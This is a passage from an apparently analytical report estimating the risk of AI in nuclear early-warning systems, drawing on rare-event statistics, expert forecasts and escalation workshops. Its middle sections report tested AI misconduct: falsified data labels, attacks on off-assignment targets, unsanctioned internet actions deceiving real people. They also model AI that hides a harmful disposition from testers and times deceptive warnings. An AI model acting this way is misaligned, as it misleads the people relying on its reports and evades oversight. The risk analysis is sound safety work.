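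A factor of 11 is good by the standards of nuclear risk estimates, but it is harder to know whether it would hold outside the experiment. Jones and colleagues assumed that the larger set contained the same kinds of prompts as the test, and they never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude ahead. They also acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect behaviour on open-ended tasks. For a warning AI, the prompts would be sensor events. A forecast based on events from quiet years would be of little use for predicting the AI's behaviour in a crisis, however well the formula fitted.

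Another approach is to deliberately make the unwanted behaviour more common and then correct the estimate. In importance sampling, analysts draw outputs from a modified model and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Rare outputs then appear often enough to count, and the weighting keeps the estimate from being inflated. Williams and colleagues suggest a related correction for catastrophic failures, because ordinary sampling can easily miss them. For example, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

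The correction is essential because a determined search might find an input that makes a warning AI lie but would never occur in service. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the danger without finding any harmful example. Its researchers would look inside the model for features that must all be active before it acts catastrophically. If there were 20 such features, each independently active on 1 input in 100, the probability that all were active at once would be 10⁻⁴⁰. That estimate would be badly wrong if one hidden aim activated them all. The group acknowledges fundamental flaws in the specific method it describes, and the approach had not beaten importance sampling in its experiments.

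Its argument for continuing is relevant to nuclear warning. An AI that is only pretending to be safe will probably misjudge a test occasionally, so its chance of acting catastrophically should be far higher than a harmless AI's, even if both are tiny. A very rough estimate could then be enough to tell the two AIs apart.

So far, researchers have mostly worked with behaviour that is easy to define. *PosteriorBench* (2026), for example, compares ways of generating rare unwanted transcripts, which it identifies by text patterns related to behaviour such as profanity or switching languages. A computer can recognise profanity immediately and can check whether a reported missile ever arrived, but it cannot determine whether the AI that reported the missile was lying or mistaken.

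### Rates that testers observed in 2026

Developers and government institutes also publish counts of actual misconduct by AI models. The table gives several from 2026. The last two rows come from the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, and the rest come from OpenAI's system card. Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model.

| Tester and model | Conduct | Count | Conditions |
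|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Serious action the user would strongly object to | 34 of 54,218 tasks (0.063%) | Replayed staff coding tasks, simulated tools |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 73 of 54,218 tasks (0.135%) | Same |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on targets outside the assignment | 60 of 499 samples (12%) | Simulated cyber tests, instructions silent about internet use |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Same | 2 of 500 samples (0.4%) | Same, but instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use |
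| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra | Falsified data labels | 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) | Simulated research task |
| Apollo, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 36 of 100 runs (36%) | Same |
| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra | Same | 0 of 20,000 runs | Same, but instructions explained the harm |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations | 9 of 43 runs (21%) | Live internet, some safety filters off |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 1 of 35 runs (3%) | Same |

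The falsified labels are the closest of these to a false warning, since in both cases an AI misreports data that people rely on. At the 0.17% rate, 100,000 sensor events a year would produce 170 malicious reports. Under the bound from the 20,000 clean runs, they would produce at most 15. The model and the task were the same, and the only known difference was an explanation in the instructions. Explicit limits on internet use similarly cut the rate thirtyfold in AISI's simulations. Because these rates depend on how the prompt is worded, an analyst who uses one is assuming similar instructions.

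The units don't match either. A run may involve hundreds of steps, so a rate per run is not a rate per output. Most of the scenarios also put the model under some pressure or temptation, so their rates are closer to rates per opportunity to misbehave. The coding tasks that OpenAI replayed are more typical of everyday work, but the company attributes most of the misbehaviour in them to over-eagerness and a loose reading of instructions. It had a higher severity level for actions that formed part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model reached it in 54,218 tasks. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such actions is still about 5.5 per 100,000 tasks. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

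In AISI's incident, AI agents working on a cybersecurity exercise took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July 2026, including attempts to deceive real people. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI found no harm from these actions and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere. It plans an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

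Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives about 16 per 100 runs, but this treats the actions as independent events. They came from only ten runs, and most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were not fully independent either, because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. A fault tree that treats malicious acts as independent events would misrepresent this incident.

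Rates also change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before OpenAI released a model, and their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate in real use. Their worst forecast was 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies, and they later observed 35.2. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model worked about as well overall. But some rates jumped between models: extremist content became about 18 times more common from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, though from a very low base. A measured rate may therefore be out of date by the time a government installs the next version. The kinds of misbehaviour tested were also fairly common. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that direct testing lacks the statistical resolution to give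 a precise probability for severe and rare misbehaviour.

### Human insiders as a reference class

An analyst could base the frequency on people in similar positions rather than on other AIs. Nuclear forces have always depended on staff who could misuse their access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should treat AI models in sensitive jobs as they treat such staff, because the models now have authorised access to classified networks and could use it to do harm.

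The paper's examples include Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who gave counterintelligence secrets to an adversary, and Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco control over part of its network. The paper uses such cases to show what insiders can do, but does not give a rate of insider misconduct. To calculate one, an analyst would need the number of cases and the total years served by everyone with similar access.

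Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people at any time had been in a position to fake a missile warning, and that none had done so in 60 years. With no cases in 60,000 person-years, the zero-failure bound would be 0.00005 per person-year. If the analyst treats a warning AI as one insider, its ceiling is therefore 0.00005 malicious reports a year. The ceiling from a million clean tests was 0.3 a year, or 6,000 times higher. Nearly all of the difference comes from treating the AI as one person instead of as 100,000 separate outputs. If the AI did the work of 50 officers and counted as 50 insiders, its ceiling would be 0.0025 a year.

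The record of known cases is also incomplete, since some insiders hid their activities for decades. The usual official definition of insider risk includes people who cause harm unwittingly, so an analyst estimating the rate of malicious behaviour must first exclude those cases.

Even an exact rate for humans might not apply to AI. An officer who faked an attack would risk dying in the war that followed, which might not deter an AI. On the other hand, an AI has no debts, and it is unclear whether it could hold anything like a personal grievance. Pistillo and colleagues add that the programmes governments use to vet and monitor staff were designed for people and may not cover AI models. They think this gap could make the risk higher from AI than from humans.

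### Independent outputs or a harmful disposition

The insider comparison raises a question about what kind of risk this is. In one model, every output carries a small independent chance p of being malicious, and the probability of at least one malicious output among n is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This probability keeps growing for as long as the AI is in use. The calculation for a million clean tests relied on this model.

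In the other model, the AI either has a harmful disposition or does not, much as an officer either is or is not a traitor. If d is the chance that it has the disposition and a is the yearly chance that such an AI acts on it, the probability of at least one malicious act in t years is

P = d × [1 − (1 − a)^t]

Suppose d is 1 in 1,000 and a is 50%. The probability in the first year is 5 in 10,000. Over ten years with the same AI, it is only about 1 in 1,000, because it cannot exceed d, the chance that the AI was harmful to begin with. Treating the ten years as independent would give about 5 in 1,000, five times too high.

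The models also differ in how much good behaviour tells us about the AI. If an AI with a harmful disposition has a 50% chance of acting on it each year, one year without harmful behaviour halves the probability that the AI is harmful, and ten such quiet years reduce it from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million. This assumes the AI is equally likely to act in any year. If it would act only in a crisis, quiet years before the crisis provide no evidence, and the probability stays at 1 in 1,000 until the crisis arrives.

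Clean test results have the same limitation. The number of tests matters much less than how often a harmful AI would reveal itself. If it had a 1% chance of doing so even once in a million tests, passing them all would lower the probability of a harmful disposition from 0.001 to 0.00099. If it revealed itself once in every 100,000 tests on average, a million tests would almost certainly detect it.

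Neither model fits the observations from 2026 neatly. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36% of Apollo's runs and GPT-6 Astra in 0.17%, so the tendency differs greatly between AIs, as the disposition model would suggest. But each AI misbehaved in only some runs, and Astra's behaviour changed with the instructions. A more realistic calculation would give each AI its own uncertain rate of malicious behaviour and let that rate depend on the situation. Any error in the estimated rate would then affect every year in which that AI was in service.

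### Copies of one model at several sites

A government might install the same AI at several warning sites. All the copies would have the same disposition, which would affect the risk in two opposite ways.

With the same illustrative numbers, if ten sites all use one model and harmful copies act independently, the chance that at least one copy acts in a given year is about 1 in 1,000. If the sites used different AIs with unrelated dispositions, the chance would be about 5 in 1,000. Using one model everywhere therefore makes it less likely that at least one site will produce a malicious report.

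Using copies of the same AI at different sites makes matching malicious reports far more likely. The chance that two particular sites both produce a malicious report in the same year is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 4,000. With unrelated AIs, it is 0.0005 × 0.0005, or 1 in 4 million. Officers at one site who called the other for confirmation would be relying on a second copy of the AI that had deceived them.

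Which effect matters more depends on how officers treat a lone report. Suppose there are two sites, and a lone malicious report leads to a launch once in 10,000 cases, while a matching pair does so once in 100. If any two reports in the same year counted as a matching pair, the annual chance of a launch would be about 2.6 in a million with a shared model and 0.1 in a million with unrelated ones. In practice, two copies acting at random times would rarely act close enough together to match, but copies waiting for the same event, such as the start of a crisis, could do so without communicating.

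Replacing the AI is similar to adding sites. If a government installed an unrelated model every year, each model would have a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful disposition, and the ten-year probability would return to about 5 in 1,000. Successive versions from one company often share training data and methods, so the true figure would probably fall between 1 and 5 in 1,000.

### Expert judgement

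Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model has a harmful disposition, so somebody has to judge it. One way is to ask experts for a separate probability for each step: that a model has aims its developers did not intend, that tests fail to reveal them, that a false warning would serve those aims, and that the model acts in a given year. The test results described above can inform some of these judgements but can't replace them.

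Breaking the problem into steps makes an expert's reasoning easier to check, but it can also produce almost any answer. Four steps at 10% each give 1 in 10,000, and six give 1 in a million. An expert who adds more steps will reach a lower number unless each probability is conditional on the steps before it. For instance, a model that has already hidden its aims from testers is presumably more likely than average to be able to deceive officers.

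The step about aims has the least evidence. AISI concluded that its agents broke the rules to complete their assigned task. An AI that classifies sensor data would have little obvious reason to invent an attack, unless its training had rewarded it for raising alarms. AIs could therefore break rules often in cyber tests and still give false warnings very rarely. But an expert who sets the probability of this step close to zero must be confident about what an AI with unintended aims would want.

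Experts also get no feedback on such judgements. The event has never happened, so a correct forecast of a tiny probability looks the same as one that is 100 times too low. Some specialists decline to give numbers. Stix and colleagues, for example, expect that society will probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually, but they state that they do not quantify the risk or assess how likely any particular scenario is.

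## What do experts and forecasters estimate?

The calculations so far build a probability from its parts. Researchers can also ask informed people to estimate the probability directly, which is called judgmental forecasting. Analysts can compare a model's output with forecasters' estimates of the probability of nuclear catastrophe from all causes, since one cause can't contribute more than the total. Forecasters can also estimate the probability of factors missing from the fault tree, such as governments adopting AI or a mistaken launch killing 10 million people.

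### The chance of a catastrophe by 2045

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of this kind, published as *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). In it, 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among specialists, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among a sample of 401 members of the American public.

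To compare these answers with a model, an analyst has to turn them into annual rates. Rearranged for a probability P over t years, the earlier formula gives

λ = −ln(1 − P) / t

Over the 21 years between the survey and 2045, a 5% probability works out to about 0.24% a year, 1% to 0.05%, and the public's 10% to 0.5%. This conversion assumes the risk is the same every year, which few participants are likely to have believed.

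Estimates also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the specialists ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or roughly 0.05% to 1% a year, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15% to 2.3%. Since a quarter of the specialists answered 18.5% or more, their mean must be at least 6%. Participants with high estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and new military technology. Those with low estimates trusted deterrence and safety mechanisms, and some argued that 10 million deaths would require a large exchange aimed at cities.

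Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) announces an October 2025 seminar on an article based on the survey. The announcement gives the same medians and presents judgmental forecasting as a complement to formal models.

Earlier surveys produced different rates, partly because they covered different events. In 2005, 79 security specialists gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. A single bomb could have counted as an attack. In the institute's 2022 tournament, specialists gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2030. Williams, Karger and colleagues convert this to 0.11% a year.

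### Why the false-alarm model gives a higher number

Barrett and colleagues' base-case median of 0.9% a year is nearly four times the specialists' rate and about 19 times the superforecasters'. The survey figures in this table are converted from the survey's medians.

| Estimate | What it counts | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm model, median | US or Russian launches after a false alarm | 0.9% |
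| Specialists, by 2030 | Inadvertent detonations by any state | 0.23% |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | Same | 0.02% |
| Specialists, by 2045 | More than 10 million deaths, any nuclear cause | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, by 2045 | Same | 0.05% |

The model includes every mistaken launch by two countries, however few people it kills, while the headline forecasts cover only catastrophes, but from every cause, including deliberate attacks and wars in Asia. A launch rate higher than the catastrophe rate is therefore consistent with the forecasts, as long as most mistaken launches would kill fewer than 10 million people.

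But that condition is hard to meet. When Williams, Karger and colleagues asked which rivalry would be the main cause of a catastrophe, specialists typically gave Russia and NATO a probability of 20% to 25%. That share of the total risk is about 0.05% or 0.06% a year. Even if every such war began with a false alarm, a launch rate of 0.9% a year would be consistent with this estimate only if at most 7% of mistaken launches killed 10 million people. That seems low for launches intended as retaliation against a full-scale attack.

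The disagreement is clearer in the survey's question about inadvertent detonations, which uses Barrett and colleagues' definition. The median specialist gave a 1.3% chance of one before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%. The model's rate of 0.9% a year implies about 5% over the same period. Most participants therefore seem to think mistaken launches are rarer than the model suggests, although 5% is well inside the specialists' middle range of 0.1% to 10%.

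Neither the model's estimate nor the specialists' is well supported. The model's probability of a launch in calm times comes mostly from its prior. The specialists surveyed came largely from universities and think tanks, where few people would have access to current alarm records. The 0.9% figure seems to be towards the high end of informed opinion.

Forecasters who estimated the probability of nuclear war by 2045 presumably allowed for some use of AI in warning systems. An analyst who starts from their estimate and adds the risk from AI errors would therefore count part of that risk twice. The false-alarm model doesn't have this problem because it leaves AI out.

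### What the survey asked about AI and accidents

The survey covered AI through a proposed policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would develop a shared method of assessing AI models in NC3 and agree to a moratorium on high-risk ones. The median specialist thought the policy would cut the probability of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. No participant whose answer the researchers analysed expected it to raise the risk. Specialists gave the policy a 20% chance of adoption, and superforecasters 9%.

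The share of nuclear risk that comes from AI could be larger than the 20%, because the policy leaves out four nuclear-armed states and permits lower-risk AI, or smaller, because talks between the five governments might reduce other dangers. The annual risk from AI also depends on the calculation. Treating the 20% as AI's share gives about 0.05% a year for specialists, but the median specialist's reduction in percentage points gives about 0.02%. That reduction was 0.5 points over 21 years, while 20% of 5% would be a full point. The two differ because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians.

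None of these forecasting projects reports a median specifically for nuclear war caused by AI, so the policy question is the closest substitute.

Participants also considered fail-safe reviews, in which each nuclear-armed state would look for ways that false alarms, technical faults or human error could lead to nuclear use. Specialists expected these reviews to cut the risk by 20%, while superforecasters expected a 10% cut. Some participants thought worry about AI might persuade governments to carry them out. Sceptics replied that the reviews deal mainly with accidents, which they considered a small part of the danger.

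Specialists and superforecasters differed on how much of the danger comes from mistakes. Specialists thought an inadvertent detonation before 2030 was slightly more likely than a deliberate one (1.3% against 1.0%), whereas superforecasters thought a deliberate one was five times as likely (0.5% against 0.1%). For an accidental detonation, in which a weapon explodes without any order from leaders, the median estimate was 1.0% among specialists and 0.05% among superforecasters. The median participant in each group said that such an accident would leave the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. Roughly 15% of participants would lower their estimate because they thought the shock might lead governments to act.

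### Will governments put AI into nuclear command?

An AI can cause a false alarm only if a government installs it, so an estimate of future risk needs to include the probability of adoption. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker et al., 2022) reports forecasts of adoption from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The table gives the median forecasts from September 2022 of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, who rank in the top 2% on the platform.

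| Event before 2028 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A neural network is an essential part of NC3, according to public reports by 2038 | 20% | 15% |
| Formal end of the "no first use" policy | – | 5% |
| Nuclear test detonation | – | 8% |
| Military action in contested territory with at least five deaths | – | 27% |

They also gave a 19% chance of a deadly air or sea incident between American and Chinese forces.

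The forecasters thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks, because it had made AI a priority and had fewer old systems to replace. China's figure is lower because the question requires public evidence of adoption. One forecaster put American adoption at 60% with a 35% chance of disclosure, and Chinese adoption at 70% with a 15% chance of disclosure. Multiplying these gives 21% for the United States and about 11% for China.

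A risk model needs the probability of adoption, including secret adoption, because a secret AI can fail too. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI in the warning chain would add 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of launch. Multiplying by the published 20% gives 0.02 percentage points, and using that forecaster's 60% gives 0.06. Even then, the definition fits poorly because it covers uses such as planning missile trajectories, choosing targets and removing noise from signals. A neural network that only planned trajectories could not produce a false warning of an attack.

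As of October 2026, the deadline for these events is more than a year away. No government has confirmed that an AI classifies missile launches, and the AI question can't resolve as "no" until 2038. The project's forecasters also estimated when reports would show that each country had fielded an armed unmanned naval vessel. Their median dates, September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China, have passed, so that question could provide an early check on their accuracy.

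### From a mistaken launch to 10 million deaths

In the last step of the estimate, an analyst multiplies the model's launch rate by the chance that a mistaken launch becomes a catastrophe. That chance depends on how many weapons the country fires, what they hit and how the other side responds. A leader who believes that hundreds of missiles are on their way may order a very large strike, and the country it hits has strong reason to retaliate. A smaller nuclear power might fire one or two weapons, and the other side might accept that it was a mistake.

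The survey by Williams, Karger and colleagues provides a rough value for the chance that a mistaken launch leads to catastrophe. If an inadvertent detonation happened before 2030, the median participant in each group would triple their estimate of a catastrophe by 2045. Tripling the group medians gives about 15% for specialists and 3% for superforecasters. Multiplying these by the model's launch rate of 0.9% a year gives about 0.14% and 0.03% a year. Someone who expects a mistaken launch between the United States and Russia to become all-out war might use an illustrative 90% instead, which gives 0.81% a year.

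The 15% is probably too low for a Russian or American launch, because the question covers detonations by any state, including one with a small arsenal. It also includes catastrophes that would have happened anyway, so it doesn't measure escalation alone. The researchers warn that these conditional forecasts reflect both what an event would cause and what it would reveal about the world.

### Carnegie's escalation workshops

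*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) reports on three workshops about escalation that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, held in 2024. The workshops brought together 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts, and dealt separately with US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop used four scenarios set in 2029, all of which began with a crisis in which 25 people had died.

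Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from one threshold to another. The thresholds were 100 further deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and an adversary's nuclear attack on a US state. Participants could also estimate the chance of skipping thresholds. They discussed their reasoning but kept their estimates private so that they would not anchor on each other's.

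In one of the China scenarios, the estimates for an attack on a US state differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once every second, such an attack would occur after 11 seconds on average by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Kwong and colleagues accept that differences between extremely small estimates may mean little, but think the difference between these two is real. Some of the gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. A participant who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000, while one who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion.

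Participants also disagreed about which of 16 routes would lead from the opening crisis to an attack on a US state. Their numbers implied, on average, a 70% to 75% chance that such an attack, if it happened, would come by the route each considered most likely. But in every scenario, participants chose at least five different routes as the most likely. In one North Korean scenario, a participant was almost certain that an attack would come directly from the opening crisis, the route closest to a launch on a false alarm, while another was certain that it would pass through every threshold.

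Participants agreed more about what happens after first use. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to stop at regional use by the adversary and least likely to end with an attack on a US state. These estimates are weak support for a low value for the last factor in the model, because Kwong and colleagues counted any detonation outside a country's own territory, including a test, as nuclear use, and participants generally expected first use to be a test or demonstration. A war is much easier to stop after an explosion over an empty sea than after a mistaken strike on missile silos and command posts.

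The last threshold isn't equivalent to 10 million deaths either. One detonation high above Alaska would cross it, while a nuclear attack on Seoul could kill millions without crossing it.

The workshops are more directly useful for the crisis branch of the false-alarm model. Their estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people had died by then. Warning officers could therefore face an alerted opponent, and be more likely to believe a false alarm, before a conflict looked like a war. An analyst who starts the crisis branch only when heavy fighting begins would miss this period.

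### Where nuclear winter matters

Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. Researchers dispute how much soot would rise high enough to do this and how long it would stay there. The dispute matters for estimating whether smaller wars that would kill a few million people directly could pass a threshold of 10 million deaths through famine. It hardly affects the estimate for an all-out war between the United States and Russia, since blast, fire and fallout alone could kill that many.

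Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of mistaken launches lead to an all-out war, 40% to a limited one and 20% to no further exchange. The last factor is then 40% if limited wars stay below the threshold, and 80% if famine pushes all of them above it. In that case nuclear winter would double the estimate, which is a small change compared with the disagreements about escalation, though nuclear winter's effect on total deaths could be far larger.

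### How far can judged probabilities be trusted?

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within one to six months. Williams, Karger and colleagues acknowledge little evidence of accuracy over longer periods. Nuclear use has also been too rare to test anyone's calibration (whether events given a 1% chance, for example, happen about 1% of the time). Ezra Karger, one of the survey's leaders, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

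The few forecasts whose deadlines have passed provide very little evidence about which forecasters are more accurate. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists several from the autumn of 2022. In October the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within 12 months, and in November the company Good Judgment gave 5%. Russia did not detonate one. The two forecasts had implied an 84% and a 95% chance of that outcome, so it favours Good Judgment's by a factor of only 1.13. By the same arithmetic, if the world reaches 2045 without a catastrophe, that outcome will favour the superforecasters' 1% over the specialists' 5% by a factor of just 1.04.

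Some analysts prefer the superforecasters' estimates anyway. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), discussing engineered pandemics, argues that pessimists may be more likely to become specialists in catastrophe and that their work doesn't necessarily correct their pessimism, whereas superforecasters learn from their failed predictions. But that feedback comes from common events, so a forecaster who always gave disasters too low a probability would seem highly accurate until one occurred.

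Discussion doesn't seem to settle the matter. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters had four months and financial incentives to persuade each other. Neither group's views changed much. The Carnegie workshops found no relationship between participants' expertise and their estimates.

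The institute can't wait for the outcomes, so it has tried an indirect test of forecasting accuracy. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked participants to predict the median specialist's answers, because people who do this well have sometimes also forecast more accurately. Superforecasters were better at predicting specialists' views on the chance of catastrophe, but specialists were better at predicting their colleagues' views on events before 2030. The test therefore didn't identify a more reliable group. Some of the survey's other questions should provide better evidence when they resolve in 2026 and 2030.

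Wording is another weakness. The Metaculus question mixes adoption with disclosure, and the Carnegie workshops set no time limit on a crisis. Forecasters there said a one-year limit would have lowered their estimates, while some nuclear specialists said it would have made little difference to theirs. Some Carnegie participants also struggled with conditional probabilities, even after practice, and the institute had to drop at least one contradictory or mistaken forecast from each of 50 participants, out of 151.

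Defenders of explicit numbers mainly argue that people act on probabilities whether or not they state them, and that words hide disagreement. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, US military chiefs put the chance of success at 30% but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean good odds. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Kwong and colleagues add that the very wide spread in their results comes from real disagreement about how wars escalate, which would exist even if nobody wrote down a number.

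Numerical estimates can also seem more precise than they are. Kwong and colleagues advise forecasters to round their estimates to one significant figure or the nearest power of ten, and to publish the range of individual answers. Reported this way, the specialists' forecast would be about 0.2% a year, with the middle half of answers between 0.05% and 1%.

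## How much does the estimate change when the inputs change?

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. Most inputs to an estimate of the risk from AI in nuclear early-warning systems are judgments, and reasonable people could choose values that change the estimate by a factor of hundreds.

When an estimate is the product of several factors, multiplying any one of them by ten multiplies the result by ten, however large or small that factor was. But a probability can't exceed 1, so a probability of 0.5 can at most double, while one of 0.001 can increase up to a thousandfold.

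When the estimate is the sum of the risks from several causes, only changes to the larger ones affect it much. If one cause contributes 99% of the total and another contributes 1%, multiplying the smaller one by ten raises the total by only 9%.

### A combined illustrative estimate

Every number in this example is illustrative. The earlier malfunction example, in which the two checks failed independently, gave 2.5 launches per 100,000 years. For malicious behaviour, suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful disposition and a 50% chance of acting on it in a given year. Its false report has a 50% chance of passing the checks, and a report that passes has a 1% chance of leading to a launch:

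0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0000025

For deliberate deception by the AI, the estimate is 2.5 launches per million years, a tenth of the estimate for malfunctions. It uses a 50% chance that a deceptive warning passes the checks, 200 times the 0.25% for an unintentional error, because a deceptive AI could choose when to send the warning and make it match what officers expect.

The chance of a harmful disposition is the input with the least evidence, so the table varies it and holds the others fixed. Rates are for the AI's first year in service, in expected launches per million years.

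| Chance of a harmful disposition | Malfunction | Malicious behaviour | Total | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25 | 0.25 | 25.25 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 25 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 9% |
| 1% | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 25 | 250 | 275 | 91% |

The two causes contribute equally to the total when the chance of a harmful disposition is 1%. If two experts put that chance at 0.01% and 0.1%, their inputs differ tenfold but their totals differ by only 9%. If they put it at 1% and 10%, their totals differ by a factor of 5.5.

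The crossover point depends on the other inputs. If a single fault defeated both checks in 10% of false alerts, malfunction would cause about 1,020 launches per million years, and malicious behaviour would cause as many only if the chance of a harmful disposition were 41%.

The 1% chance of a launch appears in both branches, so multiplying it by ten multiplies every total in the table by ten. Inputs that appear in only one branch have less effect across the table.

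Analysts must also measure the risk from each cause in the same way before adding them. In its guide on proposed changes to reactor licences, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows analysts to add the mean risks from independent hazards, but warns that the figures for some hazards may be biased upwards and others downwards. The same problem could easily arise here, because a million clean tests could not rule out up to 0.3 malicious reports a year. With the same 50% and 1% for the later steps, that upper limit becomes 0.0015 launches a year, or 60 times the malfunction figure. Because the malfunction figure is a best guess, adding the two would give a total that is neither a best guess nor an upper limit.

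### How uncertainty compounds

Extending the malfunction chain to nuclear catastrophe requires a fifth factor, the chance that a launch leads to 10 million deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 0.5 and that all five values are medians. Suppose also that each factor follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, with a 90% interval from a tenth of its median to ten times its median.

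If all five factors were ten times too low, the product would be 100,000 times too low. But independent guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The variances of their logarithms add, so the 90% interval for the product extends by a factor of

10^√5 ≈ 172

either way. The top of the interval is nearly 30,000 times the bottom. This is wider than the target that Hellman (2020) sets for his own estimates of nuclear war, which is an order of magnitude or, if need be, a few.

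The mean also rises. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Each factor has a σ of about 1.4. For the product, σ² is about 9.8, so the mean is e^4.9 times the median, or about 134 times.

With the illustrative values, the median is 0.0000125 catastrophes a year, or one in 80,000 years. The mean is about 0.0017, or one in 600 years. Both use the same central guess for every factor, so the gap comes entirely from uncertainty about those factors.

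Part of the gap arises because the lognormal distribution allows probabilities above 1. A factor with a median of 0.5 and a tenfold range has a mean of 1.33, which is impossible for a probability. Capping the four probabilities at 1 lowers the mean to one catastrophe in roughly 1,800 years, which is still about 44 times the product of the medians.

The factors may not be independent either. Under NRC guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk models, analysts should assess the state-of-knowledge correlation, which arises when the same gap in knowledge affects several inputs. Suppose two copies of a program check each alert, and an analyst thinks the program's miss rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is 5%, and squaring it gives a 0.25% chance that both copies miss. But both copies have the same unknown rate, so the analyst should instead average 0.01² and 0.09², which gives 0.41%.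 This is 64% higher even if the copies fail independently on each alert, and a shared fault would raise the chance further.

If all five factors in the chain were perfectly correlated, the interval would extend 100,000 times either way after all.

### Mean or median?

A minister deciding whether to install an AI this year needs the mean risk. If there is a 10% chance that the annual risk is 1% and a 90% chance that it is zero, the probability of a catastrophe this year is 0.1%. The median is zero, so using it would leave out this risk entirely. Mean risks from different causes can also be added together, which generally doesn't work with medians.

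The mean of a very wide distribution depends mostly on the highest values, which have the least evidence behind them. In the five-factor example, before capping, the mean is higher than 94% of the possible values, and the top 5% of values account for 93% of it. A small change in how an analyst draws that upper tail could change the mean a lot. The median is more stable and represents the analyst's central guess.

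Reports should give both the mean, once in 600 years, and the median, once in 80,000 years. Readers who saw only the mean might think it was a typical value, and those who saw only the median would miss most of the expected harm.

The median can also move in a misleading direction. If an analyst becomes less sure of every factor but keeps each factor's mean fixed, the mean of the product stays the same while its median falls. Going from complete certainty to a tenfold range on all five factors would lower the median by a factor of 134, which could be mistaken for a reduction in risk.

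Over long periods, even the mean annual rate gives the wrong probability of war if the rate is uncertain. Hellman points out that at 1% a year, a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war in a lifetime of about 85 years (the chance is about 57%). Suppose instead that the rate is equally likely to be 0.02% or 4% a year, which averages about 2%. Putting 2% into the formula gives an 82% chance of war over 85 years. The correct method is to calculate the probability for each rate and average the two, which gives 49%. The result is lower because war is unlikely over a lifetime at the low rate, and the probability at the high rate can't exceed 100% to compensate.

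### What Barrett and colleagues tested

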